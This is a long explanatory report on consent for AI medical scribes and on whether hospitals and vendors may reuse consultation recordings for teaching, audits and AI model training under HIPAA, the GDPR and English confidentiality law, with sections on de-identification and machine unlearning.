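Some purposes are contentious even when nobody profits. *Self-monitoring of health* surveyed only 21 people about data from consumer devices such as fitness trackers. They had few objections to drug development or basic research, but were divided over comparisons between ethnic or socio-economic groups. A hospital has to make such comparisons to check whether it treats all its patients equally well, so it cannot assume that patients will welcome every quality project.

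### How clinics ask

Lawrence and colleagues also reviewed public documents from health care organisations. The most common way to get consent was for the clinician to ask for a spoken yes at the start of the visit, and the second most common was a written form. Vendors' materials mostly left consent to the hospital.

One doctor in the Toronto study, at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a ten-to-fifteen-minute appointment to explain the scribe to a new patient. Fifteen of the study's 17 doctors described introducing the scribe as a burden. Several New York clinicians wanted someone else to ask for consent, at check-in or registration. Others preferred to ask just before they pressed the record button, because anything else felt "sneaky".

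At Davis, 43% of patients preferred to learn about the scribe when they booked the appointment, 32% in the examination room and 15% on arrival at the clinic. According to *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout* in Becker's Hospital Review, 57% preferred a face-to-face conversation and 45% found email acceptable. In Watford, 24 of 54 patients wanted the clinic to ask every time it used the scribe, and only six were happy to agree once for all future visits.

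Practice in England does not match what most people want. Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* reports a finding by Healthwatch England, the official patient champion, that 81% of people want health professionals to seek explicit consent before using a scribe. But NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians that they do not need explicit consent for a patient's own care, although they should respect an objection. Its model script explains that the tool records the conversation, the clinician checks the notes and the clinic then deletes the recording, and it leaves a blank for the clinic to "detail any other uses". The script is short enough to read aloud and tells patients more than the phrase "a tool that helps with notes" does. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) found that family doctors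 and hospitals give mixed messages, and that some say they will not seek consent.

The advocacy group Digital Rights Watch found worse practices in Australia. For *Off the Record*, researchers read the privacy policies of 60 medical providers that appeared to use scribes, most of which vendors listed as customers. Four policies explained the scribe, three others mentioned audio or video recording, and 13 providers had no policy on their website. The sample was not random, and clinics may tell patients in person what they leave off their websites. The individual cases the group describes are harder to excuse. One waiting-room poster read, "by reading this, you understand that your consent is being given". A Melbourne psychiatrist told new patients to find another doctor if they did not want AI in their sessions, and one clinic's booking page did not accept appointments without consent.

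One father told the group that he learned about the scribe only when his son's doctor began saying things that seemed meant for nobody in the room. The note he later received recorded that he had consented, although nobody had asked him. Patients in California make similar claims in lawsuits. Recorded consent is therefore weak evidence of what the patient was told.

Researchers who openly record visits for AI development ask for much fuller consent. *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* describes a Mayo Clinic project in which clinicians and patients give written consent before any recording, and adult guests must agree aloud. The team does not record if a guest declines or a child is present, and patients can have the recording paused at any time. A vendor that trains its models on scribe recordings may collect much the same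 material from patients who only said "go ahead" at the start of a visit.

### Clinicians who cannot answer

Nearly all the New York patients said that, in deciding whether to consent, it mattered to them how the clinic used the audio, where it went and who had access. Many of the clinicians were unsure how the data was stored or secured. One physician who had asked was uncomfortable to learn that the audio would be kept for up to a year and that the product team would study the transcripts to improve the technology. In Toronto, one doctor could not confidently answer questions about storage and access from patients with mental or sexual health concerns. Some of the doctors there had received training materials from their clinics, but most had tried out products on their own.

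This ignorance matters because patients rely on their doctors to have checked the vendor. One New York patient assumed that a well-regarded hospital would only use a tool its lawyers and privacy specialists had approved. In Watford, slightly more patients trusted their doctor to use the scribe properly (30 of 54) than trusted the health system to protect their data (26 of 54). If the doctor knows no more about the vendor than the patient does, trust in the doctor is not a good reason to accept what the vendor does with the recording.

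Hospitals can fix part of this cheaply. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that after its survey, UC Davis gave clinicians information about security and retention so they could answer questions. It also required vendors to use servers in the United States and delete recordings within ten days, which leaves clinicians with less to explain.

### What patients leave out

Patients who know they are being recorded may say less. At a routine physical, 63.1% of the New York patients said they would behave no differently if a scribe was running. But 35% were likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient was terrified that someone could collect information about women's health and use it against her.

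A much larger poll found the same pattern. For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults in April 2026. Almost half (48%) were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, compared with 29% for sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. However, a patient who dislikes the scribe may still tell the doctor everything. In Watford, 16 of 54 patients thought they would be less open, and 24 disagreed.

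These are all predictions about what people would do. The Toronto doctors described what they had seen, though they could only suspect what patients kept back. Seven of the 17 thought that a scribe made some patients reconsider what to disclose, even after agreeing to its use. One man asked his doctor to turn the scribe off even though the doctor had promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man did not want anybody else to form an opinion of him or write a note about him, a concern that better rules on data would not have addressed.

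Another Toronto doctor, however, said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard now that the doctor was not typing. A scribe may therefore lead some patients to say more and others to say less, but none of these studies compared what patients disclosed with and without one.

When patients do withhold information, their own care suffers first. A doctor who is not told about a patient's drug use may prescribe something dangerous. The omission then affects every later use of the recording. An auditor reading the transcript might conclude that the doctor never asked the right question, when the patient had avoided the subject. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients choose where the scribe is used, for example at routine visits but not during mental health assessments.

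## When does the law allow reuse without asking the patient again?

Hospitals can lawfully use a recording in many ways the patient never agreed to, because health privacy law mostly regulates what information is used for and treats consent as one of several legal grounds for using it. Under HIPAA, for example, an American teaching hospital can play a recorded consultation to its own trainees without the patient's permission. The hospital would need her written authorization for one of its doctors to play the same clip at a conference if she could be identified from it. Her agreement to the scribe doesn't change either rule.

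American, European and British law treat the five uses differently. Professional rules and other laws also apply, so a hospital may still need to ask the patient about a use that privacy law permits.

### United States: the hospital's own operations

HIPAA applies mainly to health care providers and insurers. They do not need a patient's permission to use her information for treatment, payment or *health care operations*. The definition of operations in *§ 164.501 Definitions* (eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations) covers quality assessment and improvement, patient safety activities, reviews of professional competence and performance, accreditation, auditing and business planning. It also covers programmes in which "students, trainees, or practitioners" in health care learn under supervision.

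Under HIPAA, writing the note is part of treatment, while debriefing, in-house teaching and quality measurement fit the definition of health care operations. A trauma team that watches a recording of its own resuscitation is improving quality. A lecturer who plays a clip to the hospital's residents is running a training programme, and a department head who scores consultations is evaluating performance. HIPAA permits the teaching and the scoring even though the patient agreed only to a note.

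The word "training" is less ambiguous in this definition than on consent forms. The definition covers people who work in health care or are preparing to, and a separate phrase adds the training of "non-health care professionals". A language model belongs to neither group, so a hospital cannot count model training as staff training.

The operations also have to be the hospital's own. A hospital may give another hospital identifiable information for the recipient's quality work or staff training only if both have or had a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. Two unrelated hospitals that want to compare how their surgeons explain treatment options therefore cannot simply swap transcripts. They could exchange a *limited data set*, which leaves out names and other direct identifiers, under an agreement that restricts its use.

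If a hospital chain buys a clinic, the clinic's recordings can go with it, because the definition of operations includes the sale of one provider to another. It does not include the sale of the clinic's archive to a software company that has no plans to become a provider or insurer.

### When a hospital needs a signature

For uses that HIPAA does not otherwise permit, the hospital needs the patient's written *authorization*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.508 Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) requires the form to identify the information, who may release it and who may receive it. The form must also describe each purpose, give an expiry date or event, and explain in plain language how the patient can revoke her permission. She signs it and gets a copy. Hospitals generally cannot make treatment depend on her signature. She can revoke the authorization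 in writing at any time, except where the hospital has already acted on it.

A spoken "yes" at the start of a visit meets almost none of these requirements. HIPAA has a looser form of permission called *consent*, which hospitals may choose to seek for treatment, payment and operations. But the regulation expressly makes this consent ineffective where HIPAA requires an authorization. This is the closest American privacy law comes to the principle De Masi and colleagues defend, that a hospital cannot treat a patient's agreement to the scribe as permission for a use that needs its own.

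One form can combine several authorizations if treatment does not depend on any of them, so a hospital could ask about a conference talk and an outside research project on the same page. A hospital always needs an authorization to sell identifiable information, and the form must tell the patient that the hospital is getting paid. It also needs one for most marketing.

Therapists' private notes have stronger protection. *Psychotherapy notes* are notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses a counselling conversation and which the professional keeps separate from the rest of the record. Almost every use needs the patient's authorization, with an exception for the hospital's own mental health training programmes. A psychiatry department could therefore discuss such notes with its trainees without asking the patient, but would need her signature to include them in an ordinary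 quality review. An AI-drafted note usually goes into the main record, so it does not get this protection. A recording that a therapist stores separately might qualify, since the definition covers notes "recorded (in any medium)", although the rule's drafters probably did not have ambient scribes in mind.

*Video Recordings of Surgical Procedures*, from the US patient safety organisation ECRI, applies these rules to surgical video. Hospitals do not need authorization to use the footage for quality improvement or to teach their own staff and students, but they do need it for a seminar or professional conference outside the institution, unless nobody could identify the patient. ECRI advises hospitals to obtain informed consent before making or using recordings, which means asking patients about some uses for which HIPAA does not require their agreement. It also notes that the Joint Commission,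 which accredits American hospitals, expects them to consider patients' privacy when they record.

### When quality improvement becomes research

Under HIPAA, a quality study counts as health care operations only if its primary purpose is not to obtain "generalizable knowledge." HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to such knowledge. Research on people may also fall under the Common Rule, a separate set of federal regulations that applies to most federally funded studies and some others. The Common Rule normally requires ethics board review and participants' informed consent.

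The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives examples of projects that are not research. In one, a group of hospitals introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then checks patients' charts to see whether staff follow it and errors fall. In another, a clinic audits charts to see whether its staff use a widely accepted test of mental capacity with older patients. Neither project needs ethics review or patient consent under the Common Rule. A project may become research if the hospital introduces an untested intervention partly to gather scientific evidence on whether it works. An intention to publish does not determine whether a project is research, because people also publish ordinary improvement work and some research is never published.

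A hospital that reads transcripts to check whether its surgeons mention the non-surgical options, as Misrai and colleagues suggest, is doing quality improvement. If it instead gives half the surgeons an untested on-screen reminder and compares the transcripts to learn whether such reminders work in hospitals generally, the project is probably research. The same staff may read the same patients' words in both cases.

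When the government first drafted the HIPAA rule, some commenters argued that the difference between research and operations is irrelevant from the patient's perspective, according to *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Bricker Graydon. They wanted the rule to require documented approval by a review board. They had a point about privacy, since a stranger reading a transcript intrudes just as much when the project is an audit. The distinction makes more sense as protection against experiments, because a trial can expose patients to something that does not work, while an audit checks whether staff follow a practice already believed to work.

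The two sets of rules also classify projects slightly differently. Under HIPAA, the classification depends on a study's primary purpose, while HHS treats a project as research under the Common Rule if it is designed to improve care and also to produce general knowledge. The same project could therefore count as operations under HIPAA and research under the Common Rule, and the hospital would then need ethics review but not a HIPAA authorization.

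Research does not always mean asking the patient either. According to HHS, a review board can waive the authorization if three conditions hold:

- the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, with a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against further reuse;
- researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the identifiable information.

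A study of ten thousand archived visits might meet these conditions, because tracing every patient would be very hard. Researchers who plan to record new visits would struggle to show that asking is impracticable when the patient is in the room. Audio also makes the first condition harder to meet, because researchers cannot destroy the voice without losing the recording.

HIPAA also lets patients authorize future research in advance, as long as the form describes it well enough that they could reasonably expect the later use. The authorization can be fairly broad, but a form that mentions only note-taking would clearly not qualify.

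Algorithm development can count as either quality improvement or research. A hospital that uses transcripts to improve its own note-drafting tool can argue that this is quality improvement, but if its main aim is a method for other hospitals to adopt, it is doing research. When a vendor uses the data to improve a product for all its customers, whether it may do so depends mainly on its contract and on whether it de-identifies the data, because the hospital's purchase alone does not make that work part of the hospital's operations.

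### European Union: is the new purpose compatible with the old one?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who uses health data to have both one of the six legal bases in Article 6 and one of the ten exceptions to Article 9, which generally prohibits using such data (Gerardi, Barud and colleagues, 2022, *Active Informed Consent to Boost the Application of Machine Learning in Medicine*). Consent is only one option on each list.

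Hospitals usually have options other than consent. Article 9 has exceptions for providing care and managing health services, for ensuring the quality and safety of health care, and for scientific research. These generally depend on EU or national law, so the details vary by country. A clinic that writes notes with a scribe can normally rely on the exception for care, and may be relying on it even when the doctor asks "Do you mind if I record this?" Gerardi and colleagues cite the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, as distinguishing consent as a legal ground for using data from consent as an ethical requirement. Patients are unlikely to notice the difference. A patient who agreed out loud may assume that she can later withdraw her agreement and have everything deleted, even though the hospital's right to use the data never depended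 on her agreement.

The GDPR's *purpose limitation* rule prohibits organisations from using data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. When a new use does not rest on consent or a specific law, Article 6(4) lists five things to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
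- the nature of the data, with extra weight for health data;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

An accuracy check by the clinic's own staff does well on this test. It concerns the note the recording was made to produce, the patient already has a relationship with the clinic, and the check has few consequences for her. Debriefing does nearly as well if the team gave the care, although the recording will often show distressed relatives who have their own claim to privacy. Teaching is less closely linked to the patient's care, so safeguards matter more. A short clip with the face blurred, shown once to a few trainees, is easier to defend than a recording on a server that every student can open.

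Using recordings to score staff is harder to assess because the main consequences fall on the doctor. The doctor's voice is also personal data, and the hospital needs a legal basis for using it against the doctor, whatever the patient thinks. Using transcripts to manage a service fits Article 9 better than using them in one doctor's appraisal.

Training a commercial model has the weakest case for reuse without new consent, for much the same reasons that make it the use furthest from what the patient agreed to. But the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, and under its preamble, research includes technological development and privately funded work. Vendors therefore have an incentive to describe product development as research. It is debatable whether improving a scribe qualifies, and even if it does, the vendor would still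 need an exception under Article 9.

National law can remove even that route. Gerardi and colleagues report that Ireland requires explicit consent for health research unless the researcher obtains a special declaration. Research on archived recordings that is lawful without consent in another member state might therefore be unlawful in Ireland.

### What changes when a European clinic relies on consent

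If a hospital does rely on consent, the GDPR comes close to the principle in De Masi and colleagues' paper. Gerardi and colleagues explain that the patient must have a real choice, and that for each operation the hospital wants permission for, it must say who it is, what data it will use and why. The patient must indicate her agreement clearly, so a pre-ticked box does not count. For health data, consent must also be explicit. The GDPR's preamble gives researchers a little more freedom by letting them describe their purposes more broadly when they cannot specify them in advance.

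The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent add that an organisation cannot swap consent for another legal basis when consent becomes inconvenient. If a hospital told patients it relied on their consent and a patient withdraws it, the hospital cannot continue the same use by claiming a legitimate interest. For a new purpose, it has to ask again unless another legal basis fits better.

These rules protect patients from being misled, but they also give hospitals a reason not to ask for consent, because asking leaves them less free to reuse recordings. A clinic that asks for consent to the scribe has to honour a withdrawal and should ask again before it adds a use. A clinic that relied on the exception for care never offered patients that choice, so it can go straight to the compatibility test. A hospital can still ask for permission to record as a courtesy, but it should tell patients which uses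 they can stop by saying no.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, creates a separate route for secondary use of health data that does not depend on consent. Hospitals and other data holders will have to make their health data available, and national *health data access bodies* will decide who may use it. Applicants will need a permit for a stated purpose and will work on the data inside a secure computing environment. The access body will provide anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if the applicant shows that anonymised data would not be enough. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029.

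The permitted purposes include scientific research, teaching at vocational or university level, improving the delivery of care, and training and testing algorithms, including AI systems. Both companies and universities can apply. The regulation prohibits using the data for advertising, to make decisions that harm the people concerned, or to exclude them from insurance or raise their premiums. It restricts how the data may be used against patients more than who may profit from it, although the surveys suggest that many patients care about both.

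The regulation lets patients opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later, instead of requiring that they be asked beforehand. Member states may override an opt-out for certain important public purposes. The opt-out applies to secondary use as a whole, and countries need not let people accept teaching while refusing commercial AI. It covers only reuse under this regulation, so it will not stop a hospital from auditing its own consultations under the GDPR.

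The scheme covers data from electronic health records, including the signed note. It is less clear whether it covers audio and transcripts, and a clinic that deletes them within weeks will have none to hand over. If the scheme works as planned, notes written with a scribe may be much easier to reuse than the audio or transcripts they came from.

### Proposed GDPR changes for AI

The EU is also considering a more direct change to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new Article 88bis would let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI systems without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). People would keep the right to object. Many AI developers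 already claim legitimate interest as their basis, but whether this is legal is disputed.

noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the proposal "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). It argues that companies' interests would generally override people's right to privacy, and that the promised safeguards merely repeat duties that already exist. For chats and social media posts this is a serious objection. Clinical recordings come under a narrower rule, because Cornelißen reports that health data could appear in AI training data only incidentally, as an unintended residue. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Nobody could describe the health data in a collection of medical consultations as an unintended residue.

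A second proposed change, Article 25a, matters more for recordings. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. The GDPR would still apply to companies that process data on a hospital's behalf, which should include a scribe vendor while it is producing notes. But it might not apply to a separate AI developer's own use of pseudonymised transcripts if the developer had no way of identifying the patients. Much would depend on whether a half-hour medical conversation can ever be unidentifiable. The EDPB would have to explain what counts as adequate pseudonymisation.

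The member states' position would change the law less than the Commission wanted. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data after the EU's privacy regulators had warned against it. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although noyb describes it as having German support. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions begin only after that.

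### United Kingdom: data protection and confidentiality

British hospitals have to satisfy two bodies of law. The UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a legal basis for using personal data, much as the European version does. Consent matters much more under the common law *duty of confidentiality*, which prevents clinicians from disclosing what patients tell them unless the patient consents or there is another justification.

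NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, which HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reported in March, treats data protection and confidentiality separately. For a scribe that helps with the patient's own care, the likely legal bases under the UK GDPR are the organisation's public task and the provision of health care. Under the duty of confidentiality, the clinic relies on implied consent. It must still tell patients at the start of the session, because NHS England thinks the technology is too new to assume that people know about it.

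A patient can stop a clinician from using the scribe by *dissenting* under the duty of confidentiality, but dissent does not affect recordings already made. She can also *object* under the UK GDPR, both to the use of the scribe and to continued storage of an existing recording, although the organisation may override her objection if it has compelling grounds. Patients in England can request copies of the audio and the transcript while anyone still holds them, and the clinic must pause deletion once they ask. According to the judge in her case, the Washington patient had no such right.

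NHS England says implied consent covers only a patient's own care. Its guidance expressly excludes research and the development or training of new AI products, which it says have different requirements. It also advises organisations to make sure suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. The guidance is not a statute, but a vendor that decides for itself what to do with the data may become a *joint controller*, with its own legal responsibility for it. *The NHS and AI Scribes*, by the law firm Spencer West, adds that reusing identifiable data for model training without an appropriate legal basis is unlawful.

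Checking the tool's accuracy has more support. NHS England accepts that organisations may keep recordings and transcripts after the clinician has approved the note if they need them to monitor safety and accuracy, and its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for continuing audits of the documentation. An organisation that keeps them has to change the promise of deletion in the sample script. The same guidance lists feedback on a practitioner's performance among the outputs that go beyond a scribe's intended purpose, so a manager who prompted the scribe to grade a doctor would be misusing the product as well as the recording.

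Other secondary uses, such as local audit and teaching, follow the General Medical Council's rules. If asking patients is impracticable and anonymised data would not be enough, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows the authorities to set aside the duty of confidentiality for medical research and certain other medical purposes, with advice from an independent committee. Patients can usually keep their information out of such projects through the *national data opt-out*, which does not apply to a scribe used for their own care.

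The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed data protection rules, and most of its changes to the UK GDPR took effect in February 2026. It lists purposes for reuse that automatically count as compatible with the original purpose, including scientific research with suitable safeguards. The Act's definition of scientific research includes commercial and privately funded work. People can also consent to a whole area of research when nobody can yet specify the exact purposes.

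As in the EU, organisations that originally collected the data on the basis of consent have less freedom to reuse it, because they generally have to ask again before using it for research. Most NHS use of scribes relies on the public task basis, so this restriction does not apply to it.

But the Act did not change the duty of confidentiality. A vendor could argue that building a better scribe is scientific research and therefore a compatible purpose, but it would still need explicit consent, section 251 approval or properly anonymised data before an NHS hospital could share recordings of its consultations. For most patients in England, confidentiality is now a stronger barrier to reuse than data protection law.

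| Use | United States (HIPAA) | European Union (GDPR) | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | No authorization; part of treatment | Usually no consent; exception for health care | Implied consent; the clinic must tell the patient, who can refuse |
| Debriefing | No authorization; part of operations | Probably compatible if the care team does it | Implied consent is plausible for the care team's own review; otherwise explicit consent or anonymised footage |
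| Teaching | No authorization inside the hospital; authorization outside it if the patient is identifiable | Depends on safeguards and national law; explicit consent is safest | Consent, unless the recording is anonymised or coded |
| Algorithm development | Operations if the hospital is improving its own service; research rules if it seeks general knowledge; a vendor needs another route | Explicit consent, or a research exception under national law; Health Data Space permits from 2029 | Outside the scribe guidance; explicit consent, section 251 approval or anonymised data |
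| Institutional quality metrics | No authorization; part of operations | Usually possible without consent under national law; harder for judging individual staff | Implied consent for local audit by the care team; outside auditors need anonymised data, explicit consent or another legal basis |

### Laws that tie permission to a stated purpose

Some laws tie the patient's consent to the purpose the clinic gave for the recording. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits AI from conducting therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for support tasks such as preparing notes. Before recording or transcribing a session for this, they must tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the client must consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A therapist who named only note-taking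 could not rely on that consent for an AI tool that searches sessions for other patterns. However, the Act regulates therapists' use of AI and does not fully cover what a vendor may do with the recording later.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same idea well beyond therapy. According to Gerardi and colleagues, an organisation that relies on consent must obtain it again whenever the purpose, method or type of information changes. Sensitive information, including health data, needs separate consent, and the law has no general exception for a company's legitimate interest. State bodies have vaguely worded exemptions, so the rule is stricter for private clinics than for government agencies.

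Vermont's telehealth laws, by contrast, prohibit recording altogether. A bill, H.84, would permit it with the patient's consent. Devon Green of the state's hospital association supported the bill in testimony on 26 March 2026, when it was still before the legislature (Green (2026), in *H.84 Recording Telehealth Visits with Consent*). The case for changing the law rested on documentation. Among clinicians from an earlier scribe pilot, the burnout rate was 69% before they used the tool, 24% at four months and 36% after a year.

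In Green's description, clinicians using the scribe first get consent to record the visit "for the purposes of documentation". Even if a telehealth patient agreed on those terms, HIPAA would let the hospital use the recording to teach its own residents.

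## Can a recording made for the medical note be used to train an AI model?

In the United States, a scribe vendor can usually train its models on a recorded visit without anyone asking the patient. The vendor must first de-identify the recording, and its contract with the hospital, which few patients ever read, must allow this. A vendor to the NHS would find it much harder to train on recordings because the duty of confidentiality also applies.

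### What the contract lets the vendor do

A hospital that buys a scribe signs a service contract and a *business associate agreement*, which HIPAA requires with any company that handles identifiable patient information on the hospital's behalf. As a business associate, the vendor may transcribe visits and draft notes for the hospital, but it gets only a few rights of its own. Abridge supplies scribes to Kaiser Permanente and many other large health systems. Its *Business Associate Agreement* lets it use patient information to manage its own business and meet its legal responsibilities, and also lets it de-identify the information.

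According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, a vendor that wants to train a model on identifiable information needs either the patient's authorization or a strong case that the training is part of the hospital's own health care operations. This view is stricter than one that counts improving a product as part of managing the vendor's own business. The firm's lawyers have seen contracts that let vendors train models without meeting either condition.

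De-identification avoids the problem. HIPAA lets a hospital give patient information to a business associate for de-identification, even if the hospital never uses the result, and HIPAA no longer applies to the data once the vendor has properly de-identified it. The vendor may then train models on the data, keep it indefinitely or share it, unless a contract or another law prevents this. Abridge's agreement gives the company the right to de-identify data and doesn't limit what it may do with the data afterwards, so any limits have to come from the main contract.

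Abridge's main contract and its business associate agreement can conflict. In the version of its *Master Services Agreement* for US government customers, the main contract determines what Abridge may do with customer data and de-identified data, even where the business associate agreement differs. The standard business associate agreement on Abridge's website instead takes precedence over the main contract. A hospital's privacy officer has to read both documents to learn what the company may do with a recording. The government contract obliges Abridge to take the steps HIPAA requires, and other commercially reasonable ones, to prevent re-identification.

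Abridge's government contract requires the hospital to obtain patients' consent, where the law requires it, for Abridge to collect and process their data to provide its services. A hospital that asks patients only about note-taking has probably met this obligation, since the clause doesn't mention model training. However, the contract defines the services to include Abridge's AI models, so the company has some room to argue, as Microsoft does, that improving a model is part of providing the service.

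The contract also lets more companies handle the recording after the patient has agreed. Abridge may give its own suppliers access to customer data, and it tells hospitals about new suppliers by updating a web page. A doctor's accurate explanation in March of who will receive the recording could be out of date by June without the doctor having heard of any change.

Patients may be unable to find out what happens to their recordings. Abridge's *Privacy Policy* excludes data from hospital customers and refers patients to their provider. Under the business associate agreement, Abridge need not give patients information directly, and patients cannot enforce the agreement because it gives third parties no rights. The provider may not know either. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Kaiser's psychiatry department in Oakland, told reporters that when her union's bargaining committee asked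 managers about safeguards, they replied that Kaiser complied with the rules and had experts to vet the technology (The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, June 2026). As a union member, she has reason to criticise Kaiser, but doctors in New York and Toronto who were not in a dispute knew little more about their vendors.

Hospitals can get better terms. Kaiser told the same reporters that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and that nobody uses its data to train AI models. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego uses the same product, but according to a lawsuit it told a patient that his recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. The difference probably comes from what each organisation negotiated. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, lists other terms that vary, including whether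 the vendor may share data with other clients and what happens to the data when the contract ends. A hospital can therefore refuse model training and still have a scribe, at least if it is as large as Kaiser. A two-doctor practice has little chance of changing a vendor's standard terms.

The standard agreement protects hospitals least when they leave. Abridge must return or destroy the patient information it no longer needs for its management and legal duties. But the hospital acknowledges that, "except in certain limited circumstances", returning or destroying the information will not be feasible. The clause refers to Abridge's terms with users of its consumer app, so the company probably wrote it with them in mind. As worded, it also covers hospital patients, so a hospital that expects everything to be deleted should have it changed.

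Patients who sign up for that app accept more explicit terms. Abridge's *Patient Terms of Use Agreement* gives the company ownership of the de-identified data it derives from their uploads and lets it use that data for "any lawful business purpose". These terms do not govern recordings that a hospital makes, but they show how much a company can reserve for itself when it contracts with a patient who has no lawyer.

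### Taking the patient out of the recording

HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. Under the *safe harbor* method, the vendor removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates, voiceprints and full-face images, and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under *expert determination*, a qualified expert analyses the data and concludes that the risk of identification is very small. Foley & Lardner warn that vendors often fail to follow either method strictly. They advise hospitals to ask which method the vendor used and to request the expert's credentials and risk analysis.

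Both methods are harder to apply to speech than to a table of blood results. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that distinguishes one person's voice from others. An audio file is arguably not a voiceprint, but anyone with speaker-recognition software can compute one from it. A vendor that wants to keep natural speech therefore can't easily satisfy the safe harbor list and will usually need an expert's approval.

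| Form | What can identify the patient | What the vendor can do | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Voice, accent, names spoken aloud, the story told | Alter the voice, cut out names | Some of the natural speech that recognition software has to learn from |
| Video | Face, body, tattoos, the room, the staff, any sound | Blur faces, crop the picture, remove the sound | Expressions, gestures and who gave which instruction |
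| Transcript | Names, dates, places, jobs, family events | Delete the details or replace them with invented ones | Context that may matter medically, such as an occupation |

For text, Microsoft describes a technique called *surrogation*, which it uses in Dragon Copilot. The software replaces each name, date or other sensitive term with a realistic substitute, so "Margaret from Leeds" might become "Helen from Hull" and the note stays readable. If the software misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the invented ones around it.

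Surrogation does little to hide a patient whose story is recognizable. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her back has hurt since the school bus she was driving slid into a river. The software can change her name, her town and the date, but anyone who saw the local news could still recognize her. To hide her identity, the vendor would have to remove the bus, the river and her job, which would also remove the cause of the injury.

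Language models make this kind of re-identification much easier. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), the computer scientist Tianshi Li tested interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published without the participants' names. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous online accounts to real people or to other accounts held by the same person. In their best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none.

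Neither experiment used medical conversations. Scientists who describe their research are easy to find because they publish it, and people who post online for years reveal more than a patient does in half an hour. Many patients have no public profile to match. However, a patient also tells a doctor her age, family history and what happened to her last week, and a searcher who already knows her, such as a former husband or an employer, needs far fewer clues than a stranger. The experiments are evidence that removing names from a conversation is not enough, but they don't show how many patients someone could find.

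Voice alteration has a similar weakness. In the *First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), run by Natalia Tomashenko and colleagues, teams tried to recognise speakers whose voices other researchers' software had disguised. The organisers measured success by the *equal error rate*, the error rate when a system wrongly matches two strangers as often as it fails to recognise the same person. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing. The best teams cut the rate by 25% to 44% compared with the standard attack, so the disguises were weaker than they had appeared in tests against that attack.

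These results matter for expert determinations because an expert judges the risk of re-identification from the tools available at the time. HIPAA sets no expiry date for that judgement, although some experts set one themselves. A hospital that lets its vendor keep de-identified transcripts should ask when somebody last tested them and against which tools. Microsoft sets no end date for its anonymised copies, so they will have to withstand tools that do not exist yet.

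### Withdrawing from a trained model

A patient who changes her mind can ask the hospital to delete her recording. Abridge's business associate agreement requires the hospital to tell the company if a patient revokes a permission that affects what Abridge may do. Deletion works only until the vendor removes the link between the recording and her name, because after that nobody can reliably identify her visit.

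Deletion becomes even harder once the vendor has trained a model. For each training example, software slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. A patient's visit usually changes many weights by tiny amounts, mixed with the effects of everyone else's data, so an engineer can't erase it from one place.

Retraining the model without a visit's recording is certain to remove that visit's influence, but it is too expensive to do for each patient who withdraws. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on that patient's data. The developer has to plan for this from the beginning, and each model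 learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate.

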